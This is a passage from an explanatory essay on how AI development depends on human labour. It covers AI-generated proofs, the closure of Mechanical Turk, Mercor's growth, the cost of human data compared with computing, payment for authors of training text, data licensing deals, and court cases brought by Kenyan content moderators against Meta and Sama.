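AI proofs most strongly challenge the assumption that a model only rearranges what people gave it. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, Subhash Khot's 2002 conjecture about how closely a computer can approximate the answers to hard problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). A month later a system built by the startup Physical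 Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in quantum computing on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider.

In these cases a person no longer had to supply the missing idea, but people had supplied the conjectures, the definitions and the earlier mathematics in the training text. OpenAI's proof also comes in a form that Lean, a proof-checking program, can verify. People wrote Lean and its library of basic results, and a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians meant by the conjecture. Human experts then worked through the Aaronson-Ambainis proof until they understood it.

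Paid mathematicians may have contributed too. In *A Stargate for Data*, an essay arguing for a vast effort to collect training data, Depue credits OpenAI's lead in mathematics largely to the deliberate collection of text and tasks, but gives no figures. Reboot's *Training large language models on my loved ones' data* describes mathematicians writing questions a model cannot answer, and says the resulting transcripts were critical to the gold medals OpenAI and Google DeepMind won at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

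Human mathematicians learn from textbooks and build on earlier results, and few people would say that their theorems are really their teachers' work. A defender of the claim can reply that the model's new proofs are still human mathematics rearranged. But if training on other people's mathematics is enough to deny the model credit for its proof, mathematicians would lose credit for their theorems too.

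### Automation's last mile

In each of these cases, some human work disappeared and new work took its place. Mary Gray, an anthropologist, and Siddharth Suri, a computer scientist, had already described this pattern in *Ghost Work* (2019). They called it the paradox of automation's last mile, in which efforts to remove human labour keep creating new kinds of it. Engineers automate most of a task and leave the awkward cases to people, whose answers help to improve the software. The better software then makes a new service possible, with awkward cases of its own.

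One example is a ride-hailing company that checks drivers' identities by comparing a selfie with a stored photograph. If a driver has shaved off his beard, the software may fail to match the two. If it does, the service sends both pictures to a worker, perhaps on another continent, who decides within moments whether the driver can start driving.

Whether the total amount of human work grows depends on volume. Suppose software settles 90% of a million such checks a day, leaving 100,000 for people. If it improves to 99%, only 10,000 remain, and the company would need ten million checks a day to keep the same workers busy. Gray and Suri give good reasons to expect that human tasks will keep appearing, but there may not be as many of them, and the same people may not be able to do them. Someone who compared selfies cannot easily move on to writing marking schemes for contract law.

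Depue gives a reason to expect that demand for the remaining tasks will stay strong. A dataset that improves a system by one percentage point may not be worth much when the system does half of a job, but it can be worth a great deal if it takes the system from 99% of the job to all of it, because the employer then no longer needs a person on hand. The argument also implies that this demand ends once a model can do the whole job, though it may return if the job changes.

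### The closure of Mechanical Turk

Amazon Mechanical Turk, the marketplace most closely associated with this kind of work, no longer exists. Amazon first built it to label data for its own shop, then launched it in 2005. The name came from an eighteenth-century chess-playing machine with a human player hidden inside, and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, called the service "artificial artificial intelligence". Customers posted what Amazon called Human Intelligence Tasks, such as labelling pictures, transcribing recordings and answering surveys, and often paid a few cents for each. Nearly 49,000 of its workers helped sort the photographs in ImageNet, a collection that led to rapid progress in image recognition after 2012.

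Amazon stopped accepting new Mechanical Turk customers in July 2026 and announced in August, with 35 days' notice, that it would close the marketplace. Amazon's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026) confirms that it closed permanently on 30 September. Customers of two other Amazon labelling services can no longer send work to Mechanical Turk workers. The only reason Amazon gave was that it had made an "assessment", according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026).

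In a 2023 experiment by researchers in Switzerland, an estimated 33% to 46% of workers used a language model to summarise the abstracts of medical papers. The experiment covered only this one job, so it doesn't show that machines had taken over the tasks in general. Still, customers had little reason to pay people for answers they could get directly from a model.

Other explanations fit just as well. Krista Pawloski, who had worked on the site since 2008 and helped to organise its workers, said that Amazon had put fewer resources into it for years while rivals arrived and many workers left for them. Insurance and travel companies were still using the site when Amazon announced the closure, and had to look for replacements. Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, describes a technology giant abandoning workers once a business built on exploiting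 them was no longer useful to it. If the customers moved to another site, their dependence on human labour did not fall.

Mercor grew quickly over the same period. Its gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese account of the same documents, reports that June's revenue was equivalent to $2 billion a year. That is about $167 million for the month, including the money Mercor passes on to contractors. The annual rate had been $1 billion four months earlier, as its chief executive, Brendan Foody, said in Outlook Business'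 *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*. Sacra's *Mercor*, a profile for investors, estimates that the rate reached $3 billion by the end of October.

Foody (2026) argues in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models become more capable. Mercor's sales are consistent with that, though he wrote it while announcing an investment in the company. He also says Mercor's network has more than five million experts, but Sacra reports about 30,000 contractors active in a week. The size of the network is therefore a poor guide to how much work there is.

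### What companies spend on people and on computing

In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang tried to compare the cost of human data with that of computing, the other large expense in building a model. They added up the 2024 revenues of data-labelling companies such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, and compared the total with the computing cost of the final training runs of leading models released that year. The labelling revenues were 3.1 times the computing cost.

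The comparison leaves out most of the computing. A company runs many experiments before it settles on a final run, and uses chips to generate synthetic data. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that about $500 million of this went on the final runs of released models. If the whole industry had the same proportions, human data would have cost about 0.31 times as much as research computing, instead of 3.1 times. Zhu and Kang's total for labelling may also be too high for their purpose, because labelling firms had customers who were not building chatbots.

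Their measure makes more sense for a company that copies a known method and can skip most of the experiments. SkyRL-SQL, a model that turns questions into database queries, needed $360 of computing and 600 annotations, which they price at about $60,000. For MiniMax-M1, a Chinese model, they estimate $500,000 of computing and $14 million of human data, which assumes that people labelled all 140,000 training examples at $100 each. But even that $14 million is only a tenth of the $142 million MiniMax spent on research computing in the first nine months of 2025, according to Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending.

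Figures for the largest companies are scarce and mostly second-hand. Garg, in *Meta's bet on Scale & the new AI data paradigm*, puts each leading AI company's spending on human data at around $1 billion a year but gives no source. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion in a year on simulated offices, websites and other practice environments for its models. They also cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on research computing in 2026, roughly double the 2025 figure. Garg's $1 billion is a little over a tenth of OpenAI's research computing spending in 2025.

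Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on research computing and $2.7 billion on running models for customers. The remaining $2.9 billion covered salaries and everything else, with no separate figure for human data. By this estimate, Anthropic spent less than $2.9 billion on data workers, and therefore less than it spent on research computing.

The gap is narrower for a single task. Barber and Denain's interviewees said most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. Barber and Denain also cite an estimate that a company then spends about $2,400 on computing to train a model on each task. A company that buys a poor task therefore wastes more on computing than on the task itself, which gives it a reason to pay for good ones. Several companies can also share the cost of a task. Two founders said that a customer who wants exclusive use pays four or five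 times as much.

Forecasts differ on whether spending on data will rise or fall. Depue estimates, without giving a source, that data suppliers are paid roughly $7 billion a year, and expects total spending on data to pass $100 billion by 2030. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report*, citing reporting by The Information, says that OpenAI at one point expected its own data costs to fall from $500 million a year to $200 million towards the end of the decade. The article doesn't make the starting year clear, and the budget may include licences for existing text as well as new work by annotators.

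### Falling dependence or a change in the work

The closure of Mechanical Turk and the growth of Mercor fit a change in the kind of labour better than a general fall in dependence. Companies buy fewer quick judgements that anyone could make and more long tasks that require training in a profession. But revenue alone cannot settle the matter, because it mixes three quantities:

spending = number of models × hours of human work per model × price per hour

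An industry can spend far more on human data while each model needs less human work. Suppose spending rises tenfold, the price of an hour rises fivefold, and the number of models triples. Total hours double, but the hours per model fall by a third. Some of Mercor's growth comes from additional customers. Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that newer laboratories such as Thinking Machines Lab already buy from Mercor, and that the company plans to seek business from Chinese developers.

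Trouble at the suppliers would be just as hard to interpret. Stephanie Palazzolo suggests in The Information's *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion* that the suppliers' boom may soon pass because they have little to protect them from competitors. One founder told Barber and Denain that AI companies were already moving more of this work in-house. Suppliers' revenue would then fall even though people inside the AI companies were writing the same tasks.

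The most useful evidence would be a count of the hours that employees and contractors work on each new model, broken down by type of work. If hours fell across every type while models kept improving, their continuing dependence on human labour would be falling. If hours of simple labelling fell and hours of expert work rose, the kind of labour would have changed. Mathematics would be a good subject to watch because one of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought that demand for mathematical tasks might be shrinking. If it keeps shrinking while models go on proving new theorems, that would suggest that models can stop depending on human teachers in at least one field.

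Measuring marginal dependence requires an experiment, such as training several copies of a model that differ only in how much recent human data they receive and comparing the results. Large companies probably run tests like this to decide what to buy, but they have little reason to publish them. Meta unintentionally created something close to a public test when it paused its work with Mercor after hackers attacked Mercor in March 2026. The work had not resumed by July. To learn from the pause, a researcher would need to know whether Meta bought the same work elsewhere.

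## The unpaid authors of training text

Contractors who rank answers or write rubrics know that somebody is paying them for data. Most of the people who wrote pretraining text had no such arrangement with an AI company. A novelist was writing for readers, a programmer was answering a stranger's question, and a reporter was working for a newspaper salary.

None of these writers did data work, since nobody set them a task to get data for a model. Much of what they did was still labour in the ordinary sense. A reporter's article, for example, may have taken a week of paid work. An argument about football on a forum is harder to classify, because it took time and effort but the people arguing would probably call it leisure. Making chatbots depended on all this writing, but that does not settle whether the companies owe the writers anything, or how much.

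### Pricing text by the hour

Kandpal and Raffel (2025) argue in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* that paying the people who wrote the training text should be the largest expense in building a language model. They studied 64 models released between 2016 and 2024. For each model, they estimated what a company would have to pay people to write an equally long body of text from scratch.

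The researchers deliberately kept their estimate low. They assumed that writers produce 30 words a minute, with no time for research or thought, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. They also priced every word the same, whether it came from a textbook or a blog comment.

cost = words ÷ 30 ÷ 60 × $3.85

A 70,000-word novel takes about 39 hours and costs about $150. A trillion words take about 556 million hours, a year's full-time work for some 278,000 people, and cost about $2.1 billion. OpenAI reports more than ten trillion tokens of text in its EU summary of the training data for GPT-6 Astra. At the usual rough rate of three-quarters of an English word per token, that text would cost at least $16 billion.

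Real writing costs far more than this method estimates. The method prices the 40 million words of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, but the fifteenth edition cost $32 million before printing, or 80 cents a word. At that rate, a trillion words would cost $800 billion.

Kandpal and Raffel put the text in each dataset at 10 to 1,000 times the cost of the training run, which includes chips, electricity and, for a few models, staff salaries. Their ratio is about 300 for GPT-4, but for DeepSeek-V3 it is 6,000, well above that range. This is partly because DeepSeek spent unusually little on training.

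The training cost also covers only final runs, which Epoch AI estimates took about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. If the same proportion held for GPT-4, the text would cost 30 times as much as the computing instead of 300 times. For a model at the bottom of the range, the two costs would be about equal.

Few companies could pay for the text they train on. Kandpal and Raffel compared the cost of the text with annual revenue at ten organisations that train large models. The cost was more than a tenth of revenue at eight of them and more than the entire revenue at three.

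### Why the bill is not a price

A sensible buyer would pay no more for a text than it would cost to have a replacement written. A seller who has already written the text and loses nothing by licensing it might accept very little. The price would fall between these two amounts, depending on how well each side can bargain.

Companies collected trillions of words for free, and would use fewer if they had to pay. Kandpal and Raffel cite research in which a model trained on the same text four times over lost little quality. A company could therefore buy a quarter of a trillion words, for about $535 million, and repeat them. It could also use public-domain and openly licensed collections, which hold hundreds of billions to trillions of words.

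Text also differs from most materials because using it does not use it up. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas explain in *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) that economists call such a good nonrival. A baker uses up her flour, but fifty companies can train on a novel and people can still read it. Kandpal and Raffel assign each model the full cost of its text, although developers train on much of the same web text. If ten companies shared the cost of writing one trillion-word collection, each would owe $214 million instead of $2.1 billion.

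Reuse can still harm a writer if the model's output competes with the writer's books. The economist Daniel Spulber (2025) made this argument in *Expert Report of Daniel F. Spulber*, for a group of authors suing Meta. He describes Chris Cowell, who spent a year on a software book. Three weeks before its release, Cowell found another book on Amazon with the same subject and title and several signs of machine writing. Spulber's examples, mostly from press reports, show that such imitations exist but not how many sales they take. Cowell's case also shows that competition from a model's output can harm a writer whether or not the model used the writer's text. His book was not yet out, so a model is unlikely to have learned from it, and he would have faced the same competitor even if none had.

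Most training text already exists and was written for other reasons, so paying for it could only encourage future writing. In *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026) expect the supply of good, varied data to shrink if its creators earn nothing. That is plausible for news, which costs money to report, but less so for forum posts, which people have always written for free.

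### One author and all authors

In the authors' case against Meta, an expert witness for the company said that a single book changed a model's performance on standard tests by less than 0.06%, which was no different from noise. Nick Vincent, who writes about the value of data, replied in April 2025 that this figure matters only if every author would bargain alone.

The arithmetic supports him. Suppose, as in the earlier example of human rankings, that each doubling of the data adds 5 points to a model's test score, and that the model trains on a trillion words. Removing one 70,000-word novel would lower the score by about half a millionth of a point. The text contains about 14 million portions of that size, and their separate effects add up to only about 7 points, however high the model scores. But if nine-tenths of the writers withdrew together, the score would fall by almost 17 points,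 and if all of them did, there would be no model. Paying writers only for their individual effect on the score would therefore leave most of the text's value with the company.

Vincent says no technical method can determine the right group size, because it depends on which writers can organise. He suggests measuring the value of whole economic sectors or groups of firms rather than single books. He also warns that results like Meta's vary with model size, training length and the choice of test.

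### Data as labour or as capital

Employees are in a similar position. One worker's absence barely affects a car factory's output, but the workforce as a whole is still valuable. *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues, 2018) argues that the prevailing view treats data as capital, an asset that belongs to the company that gathers it. The paper proposes treating data at least partly as labour, so that people could expect pay for it and bargain over it.

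In *Should we treat data as labor?*, Lanier and Weyl write that companies now treat data like free land to be discovered and claimed. They argue that a few large buyers can hold down the price of data, much as the only mill in a town can hold down wages, and that these companies then buy less data than would be best for society. Their remedies include competition, a "minimum data wage", and data unions that could negotiate, organise strikes and certify quality.

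They wrote before ChatGPT, and their examples are things people do continually, such as tagging a friend in a photograph or asking Alexa to skip a song. But writers cannot withdraw text that a company has already copied, so a union could withhold only new work, and only if crawlers complied. Kandpal and Raffel report that more websites now carry instructions for crawlers to stay away, and cite evidence that AI companies routinely ignore these instructions.

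Posting online most resembles labour in how little bargaining power each person has. Someone arguing about football online is not at work, but an AI company can do without that person's posts as easily as a large employer can do without one applicant. That is a reason to let people bargain together, whether or not posting counts as labour.

Payment can also lead more buyers to choose AI over creators' work. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a mathematical model of a platform that sells the work of two creators, for example photographers, alongside AI images trained on their work. Either photographer can leave and withdraw their pictures from training. If the platform pays nothing for training, the weaker photographer stays only while her photographs sell, so the platform keeps them cheap enough to sell. If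 it must share its AI revenue, she will stay even without sales. The platform then raises the price of photographs, and all her customers switch to AI images, which are no better or cheaper than before. Both photographers earn more, but buyers as a group are worse off.

This result depends on the threat to leave. Writers whose text has already been copied from the web cannot make that threat, so paying them would not take away any such protection.

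### What companies have paid

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas collected reported prices for training data. The deals below show how differently the sellers treated the people who made it.

| Seller and buyer | Reported price | Share for creators |
|---|---|---|
| HarperCollins, to Microsoft | $5,000 per non-fiction title | half |
| News Corp, to OpenAI | more than $250 million over five years | none |
| Reddit, to Google | about $60 million a year | none |
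| *Le Monde*, to OpenAI and Perplexity | undisclosed | 25% to journalists |
| Freepik, to unnamed AI firms | 2 to 4 cents per image | none |

HarperCollins's price of $5,000 is about 33 times the $150 replacement cost of a novel, and the author's half is about 17 times. This fits the earlier point that replacing a book would cost far more than $150. But the price of selected titles from a large publisher cannot be applied to the whole web. At $5,000 per 70,000 words, a trillion words would cost $71 billion.

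Only seven of the 24 deals that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list pay the original creators, though the list also includes company takeovers and paid expert work. *Le Monde*'s journalists got their share through their union. Jia and colleagues found that six of 73 public deals shared revenue with creators. Only 16 of the 73 had public prices, which totalled $677.3 million. Reddit had made $203 million from data licences by early 2024 and paid nothing to the people who wrote the posts.

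Licensing is also slow. The U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the authors' case, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, records that Meta tried to license books from publishers but gave up when this proved harder than it expected. The company used books from online pirate libraries instead.

Anthropic's 2025 settlement with authors is often treated as a price for training. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) divides $1.5 billion among the owners of 482,460 books. That is about $3,100 a book before costs and fees, or about four times the usual legal minimum of $750 for infringement. According to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), the judge cut the lawyers' fees to about $102 million, which leaves roughly $2,900 a book before other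 expenses. Copyright owners had claimed 91.3% of the books by April 2026, and the plan is to share any unclaimed money among those owners. An author may have to split the payment with a publisher.

Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement pays for the pirating of books. The Associated Press's *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) describes it as compensation for using pirated copies to train Claude, but Anthropic told the court that no part of the two pirate libraries was in the training data of any model it had released commercially. One objector wanted the court to stop Anthropic from training on scanned books, but the judge said this went beyond the settlement. The settlement does not license future use. It covers only books on a fixed list, which had to be registered with the US Copyright Office in time, so bloggers and forum users received nothing from it.

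### From hours worked to money owed

According to the law firm Fenwick, the judges in the Anthropic and Meta cases both ruled in June 2025, before the settlement, that copying books to train these models was fair use, which American copyright law allows without permission. Neither ruling gives writers a legal right to payment for training as such, but writers could still have a moral claim to it.

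Kandpal and Raffel's calculation shows that people spent an enormous amount of time on the text, even under assumptions that minimize that time. To conclude that the people who did this work are owed money, they also need the premise that whoever profits from work owes what it would cost to do it again. This is too strong as a general rule. A mapmaker who uses church towers as landmarks profits from the masons' work but does not owe the price of the towers. Kandpal and Raffel consider a similar objection, that an engineer who reads a blog post about the programming language Rust, speeds up her company's software and wins a promotion does not owe the blogger a share of her raise.

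Vince Chhabria, the judge in the Meta case, rejected a similar comparison between training a model and teaching children to write. He said, as quoted in Publishers Weekly, that one person could use the product to generate "countless competing works" in a tiny fraction of the usual time. His objection is about competition and would apply even if the books had taken no time to write. It gives novelists a stronger claim than forum users, who had nothing to sell. Other grounds for a claim, such as lack of consent or an unfair share of the gains, depend on what makes a transaction exploitative.

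Even if the companies owe writers something, replacement cost is one of several ways to set the amount. Kandpal and Raffel suggest studying royalties, which would spread the cost over time. OpenAI reported more than $3.5 billion in revenue for 2024, according to Jia and colleagues. If it had shared a tenth of that equally across a trillion words, a 70,000-word novel would have earned about $25 for the year, and a hundred-word forum answer 3.5 cents. Sending 3.5 cents could easily cost more than the payment, and the company would first have to find out who wrote the answer. Few web pages list their authors in a form that software can read, and a company needs more than a name to send money. A publisher or platform already has a contract and a bank account, so a buyer can pay it for millions of words at once. The writers then depend on the seller to pass some of the money on.

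## Who employs data workers, and who answers for them

AI companies often pay data workers through another firm, which also assigns the work. The AI company can end the job without ever having hired the workers. Whether it then owes them notice, compensation or medical care depends largely on who counts as their employer. Courts in Kenya and the United States have heard cases on that question, and new international and European rules address parts of it.

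### How a job passes down the chain

Suppose an AI company wants people to label video clips. It writes guidelines, decides how accurate the labels must be and agrees a price with a supplier. The supplier may be an outsourcer, a labour platform or, if the clips show surgery, an expert marketplace. The table shows who typically makes each decision.

| Decision | Outsourcer | Labour platform | Expert marketplace |
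|---|---|---|---|
| What the task is and what counts as correct | client | client | client, often with the marketplace |
| What the worker earns | outsourcer, out of the client's price | client or platform, per task | marketplace, out of the client's price |
| How fast the work goes | client's targets and outsourcer's supervisors | time limits on tasks | marketplace's managers and tracking software |
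| When the work ends | client ends the contract, then outsourcer dismisses staff | client stops posting tasks, or platform closes the account | client ends the project, or marketplace drops the contractor |
| Who signs confidentiality terms with the worker | outsourcer | platform | marketplace |

The client decides what the work is and can make it stop, whichever supplier it uses, but it usually signs nothing with the worker.

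Between 2019 and 2023 the outsourcer Sama employed people in Nairobi to moderate Facebook and Instagram posts for Meta. Moderators' sworn statements appear in *Arendse & 42 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (2023), a preliminary ruling by Kenya's Employment and Labour Relations Court in a case against both companies. One moderator, Mahlet Yilma Lemma, had applied from Ethiopia for a job as an Amharic-speaking call centre agent. Her offer letter called the job content moderation but did not explain it, and she found out what it involved during training in Nairobi.

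According to Lemma, Meta controlled the training materials, the moderation software, the standards, the number of moderators and their pay. She says she was told to watch the first and last 15 seconds of each video, spend no more than 60 seconds on an average item, and get through 500 to 1,000 items a day. At 60 seconds each, even 500 items would take 8 hours and 20 minutes. These are one side's claims in a contested case, but a court needs this kind of detail to work out who was running the job.

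Another moderator said she had signed a non-disclosure agreement and could not discuss her work even with her family. Such agreements protect users' privacy and the client's secrets, but they also make it harder for workers to compare conditions, show a new employer what they have done, or prove which client the work was for.

### What happens to $100

Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to 茄子, whose article draws on documents The Information reported on in July. At that rate, contractors received about $409 million of the $614 million that Mercor took in during the first half of 2026, and Mercor kept about $205 million.

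When an AI company pays Mercor $100, about $67 goes to the contractor. Mercor uses the other $33 to pay for recruiters, managers and software before it makes any profit. An American contractor owes about $9.50 of that $67 in Social Security and Medicare taxes, while an employee earning the same amount would owe about $5 and the employer would pay another $5. Contractors also have to pay for their own health insurance and holidays.

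Mercor is keeping a growing share of its revenue. Its gross margin, the share left after the direct costs of the work, was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. The company forecasts 46% for 2027 and 56% for 2030. If contractors' pay is the only direct cost, contractors received about $73 of every $100 in revenue in 2025 and would receive $44 in 2030.

A contractor's share of the price can fall without their pay falling. Suppose a contractor earns $1,000 for building a practice task, and Mercor sells it to one customer for $1,500. The contractor's share is 67%. If Mercor instead sells the task to three customers for $1,000 each, the share falls to 33%, but the contractor still earns $1,000. Unless the contract provides for royalties, the contractor gains nothing from the extra sales. Mercor has been moving towards products of this kind. Lazarus (2026) reported in *AI unicorn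 Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* that in July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, which designs practice environments for AI.

The same calculation isn't possible for a labeller in Nairobi, because Sama did not disclose the value of its contract with Meta. An outsourcer's share would not be comparable anyway, since the outsourcer has to pay for offices, computers and supervisors on site.

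### Why clients can leave more easily than workers

A client that owns the guidelines, the software and the accuracy targets can hand them to another supplier. Many clients already use several suppliers and can shift work between them. Hornstein, in *Venture's AI Fever Goes Nuclear*, points out the risk to Mercor if a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic switched to a rival. Mercor has already lost Meta as a customer since the hacking attack in March, according to Dina (2026) in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*.

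Switching suppliers still costs money. Sama's moderators had several weeks of training and tests before they started, and a new supplier has to find people who read Amharic or Tigrinya. But the new supplier may bear much of that cost. When Meta moved its African moderation work from Sama to Majorel, another outsourcer, in 2023, Majorel said it had already leased offices, recruited staff and begun training them.

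Workers have more to lose by moving. A good rating on one platform usually doesn't carry over to the next. Most of the moderators who sued in 2023 were foreigners who needed the job to keep their permits, and some were refugees. They also said that Majorel rejected them because they had worked at Sama, and that Meta had told it to. Majorel replied that it set its own recruitment criteria and that other people were qualified to do the work.

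This difference can hold pay down in two ways. The first is competition between suppliers. Suppose an outsourcer charges a client $9 for an hour of labelling, spends $5 on wages and $3 on the office and supervisors, and keeps $1 as profit. A rival offers $8. If the outsourcer matches that price, keeps its profit and can't cut its other costs, wages fall to $4, so an 11% cut in the price leads to a 20% cut in pay.

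The outsourcer also has power over its own staff. Economists measure this by how many workers would leave if pay fell slightly. Let e be the percentage who leave when pay falls by 1%. In the standard model, the wage that earns the employer the most is

wage = value of the worker's output × e ÷ (1 + e)

If a worker's output is worth $6 an hour after other costs, the most profitable wage is $5.40 when 9% of staff would leave over a 1% pay cut, and $3 when only 1% would. Anything that makes quitting harder, such as a permit tied to the job, reduces the share who would leave and therefore the wage.

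The model does not describe all data workers. A client that needs a heart surgeon to check answers cannot easily replace them, and the surgeon does not need the job. Big clients do not always push down their suppliers' margins either, as Mercor's margin rose while most of its revenue came from AI companies. A job can also pay more than others nearby and still pay much less than the employer could afford.

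Strong employment law can help workers negotiate a redundancy package, but it does not prevent a client from leaving. In 2025 the Canadian firm Telus laid off some 2,062 people in Barcelona, citing the end of its contract to moderate content for Meta. The main unions agreed a package. A smaller union, FIST, then sued both Telus and Meta to have the layoffs cancelled, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). More than half of the workers had started legal action over alleged pay discrimination by language and origin, and FIST calls the layoffs retaliation.

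### The smart-glasses contract

Meta sold more than seven million pairs of its Ray-Ban smart glasses in 2025. The glasses can record video, and Meta trains AI models to interpret the footage. People have to label some of it first, and Sama's staff in Nairobi did this under one of several contracts with Meta.

In February 2026 some of Sama's workers described the work to two Swedish newspapers, *Svenska Dagbladet* and *Göteborgs-Posten*. They had seen people having sex, undressing, using the toilet and handling bank details. The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract* reports that nobody had anonymised the footage, so the workers could see faces and documents. They had no way to flag clips they thought were filmed without consent, and they could lose their jobs for refusing the work. They found it distressing, but it paid better than most work they could get. Their contracts typically included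 non-disclosure agreements, so they took a risk by speaking to the newspapers.

Less than seven weeks after the newspapers published their investigation, Meta had ended its contract with Sama, and Sama had begun laying off 1,108 people. Sama issued formal redundancy notices on 16 April. TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* reports that most of the 1,108 worked on the Meta contract, so the layoffs affected many people who had probably never spoken to a journalist.

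The Next Web reports six days' notice, but Kamau (2026), in *1,100 face job losses as Meta severs ties with Kenyan content moderator*, wrote that the layoffs would take effect at the end of April, which would be about two weeks' notice. Sama said it was following section 40 of Kenya's Employment Act, which governs redundancies. Its former moderators had argued in their 2023 case that the Act entitled them to 30 days' notice.

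Meta's explanation was that Sama "don't meet our standards", but it declined to say which standards or when it had reached that view. Sama said that it was "surprised and disappointed" and that Meta had not told it of any failure. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reports that Sama tried unsuccessfully to keep the work. Annepeace Alwala, who runs Sama's Kenyan operation, said that changes to client programmes are normal in the industry and offered the staff counselling and help with the transition.

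Naftali Wambalo, a former Facebook moderator who co-founded the Africa Tech Workers Movement, said instead that Meta was punishing workers for speaking out and enforcing "standards of secrecy". Meta did not respond to that allegation.

The timing fits Wambalo's account. It also fits a decision by Meta that its supplier could no longer keep customers' private footage confidential, but even then the workers would have lost their jobs because of their disclosure. If Meta's decision was instead about the quality of the labelling, Meta would probably have records of complaints from before February, which would contradict Sama's statement that it had received no warning.

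People who had bought the glasses or been filmed by them could turn directly to regulators and courts with power over Meta. Britain's data protection regulator wrote to the company, Kenya's opened an investigation, and an American law firm sued on behalf of consumers over advertising that presented the glasses as private. The workers had no contract with Meta, so to hold it responsible for their dismissal, they would first have to show that it had some obligation to them too.

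### The Kenyan rulings on Meta

Kenya's Employment Act defines an employer as anyone who has made a contract of service with a worker, and the definition includes the employer's agent. On a plain reading, the moderators' contracts made Sama their employer. The moderators argued that Meta controlled the work and Sama was only its agent. Two lawsuits involve this dispute, and the answer has changed more than once.

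Daniel Motaung, a moderator whom Sama had brought from South Africa, sued both companies in 2022 over working conditions. In January 2023 Sama announced it was leaving content moderation, and 260 moderators were due to lose their jobs. Kiana Monique Arendse and 42 others sued in March, and 133 more people joined them. They said the redundancy was a sham because Meta still needed moderators and was hiring them through Majorel instead. According to The Eastleigh Voice, a Nairobi news site, they also said they had lost their jobs for trying to organise a union.

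Meta first argued that a Kenyan court had no power over it. Judge Nduma Nderi rejected that argument on 20 April 2023 in *Arendse & 182 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (2023), heard in Kenya's Employment and Labour Relations Court. He found that it did not matter whether the alleged violations had happened in a physical or a virtual space. Both sides repeated their arguments in Kenya's Court of Appeal, in *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (2024). Meta's lawyer said the company had no real or virtual presence in Kenya. Mercy Mutemi, for the moderators, answered that Facebook had millions of Kenyan users, earned money from them and paid Kenya's digital service tax. She cited an Australian ruling that an American games company did business in Australia because it had many online customers there. The appeal judges agreed in September 2024 that the cases against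 Meta could go ahead.

On 2 June 2023 another judge, Byram Ongaya, found that Meta was the moderators' principal employer and Sama its agent. He barred the companies from dismissing the moderators until the case ended, barred Meta from giving their work to Majorel unless the moderators kept their jobs, and ordered proper medical and psychiatric care for them. In *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* (2023), Foxglove, a British campaign group supporting the moderators, called the decision probably the first of its kind in the world.

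The moderators said they had not received the pay the court ordered, and asked it to find the companies in contempt. In December 2023 Nderi refused because he thought the companies had believed their actions were lawful, DW's *Kenya* reported. Settlement talks had collapsed in October. The moderators' lawyer said the talks failed because Facebook was insincere, according to ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*.

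All three companies appealed against Ongaya's orders. *Samasource EPZ Limited t/a Sama v Meta Platforms, Incorporated & 186 others* (2024), from Kenya's Court of Appeal, sets out their arguments. Sama's lawyer said the judge had made final findings of fact before any trial. Meta's lawyer said the contracts explicitly made Sama the employer, so Meta could neither change their terms nor stop Sama from ending them. Majorel's lawyer added that a court need not imply an employment contract with a client when the outsourcer accepts that it is the employer.

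The last of these arguments is the hardest for the moderators to answer. Courts usually look beyond a contract's terms when it leaves a worker with no employer, but Sama's staff had one. The moderators' best reply is that an employer who controls neither the targets nor the pay may be unable to fix the workers' problems. If Lemma's statement is accurate, Sama would have to ask Meta before it could obey a court order to reduce the daily quota.

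The Court of Appeal lifted Ongaya's orders on 20 September 2024, the same day it allowed the cases against Meta to proceed. *Loss and win for Meta and moderators* (Muthoni, 2024) reported that the judges considered it unfair to make such orders before hearing the companies' side, and objected that the orders had no time limit. The judges did not rule out that Meta could be the moderators' employer, and that question went back to the trial.

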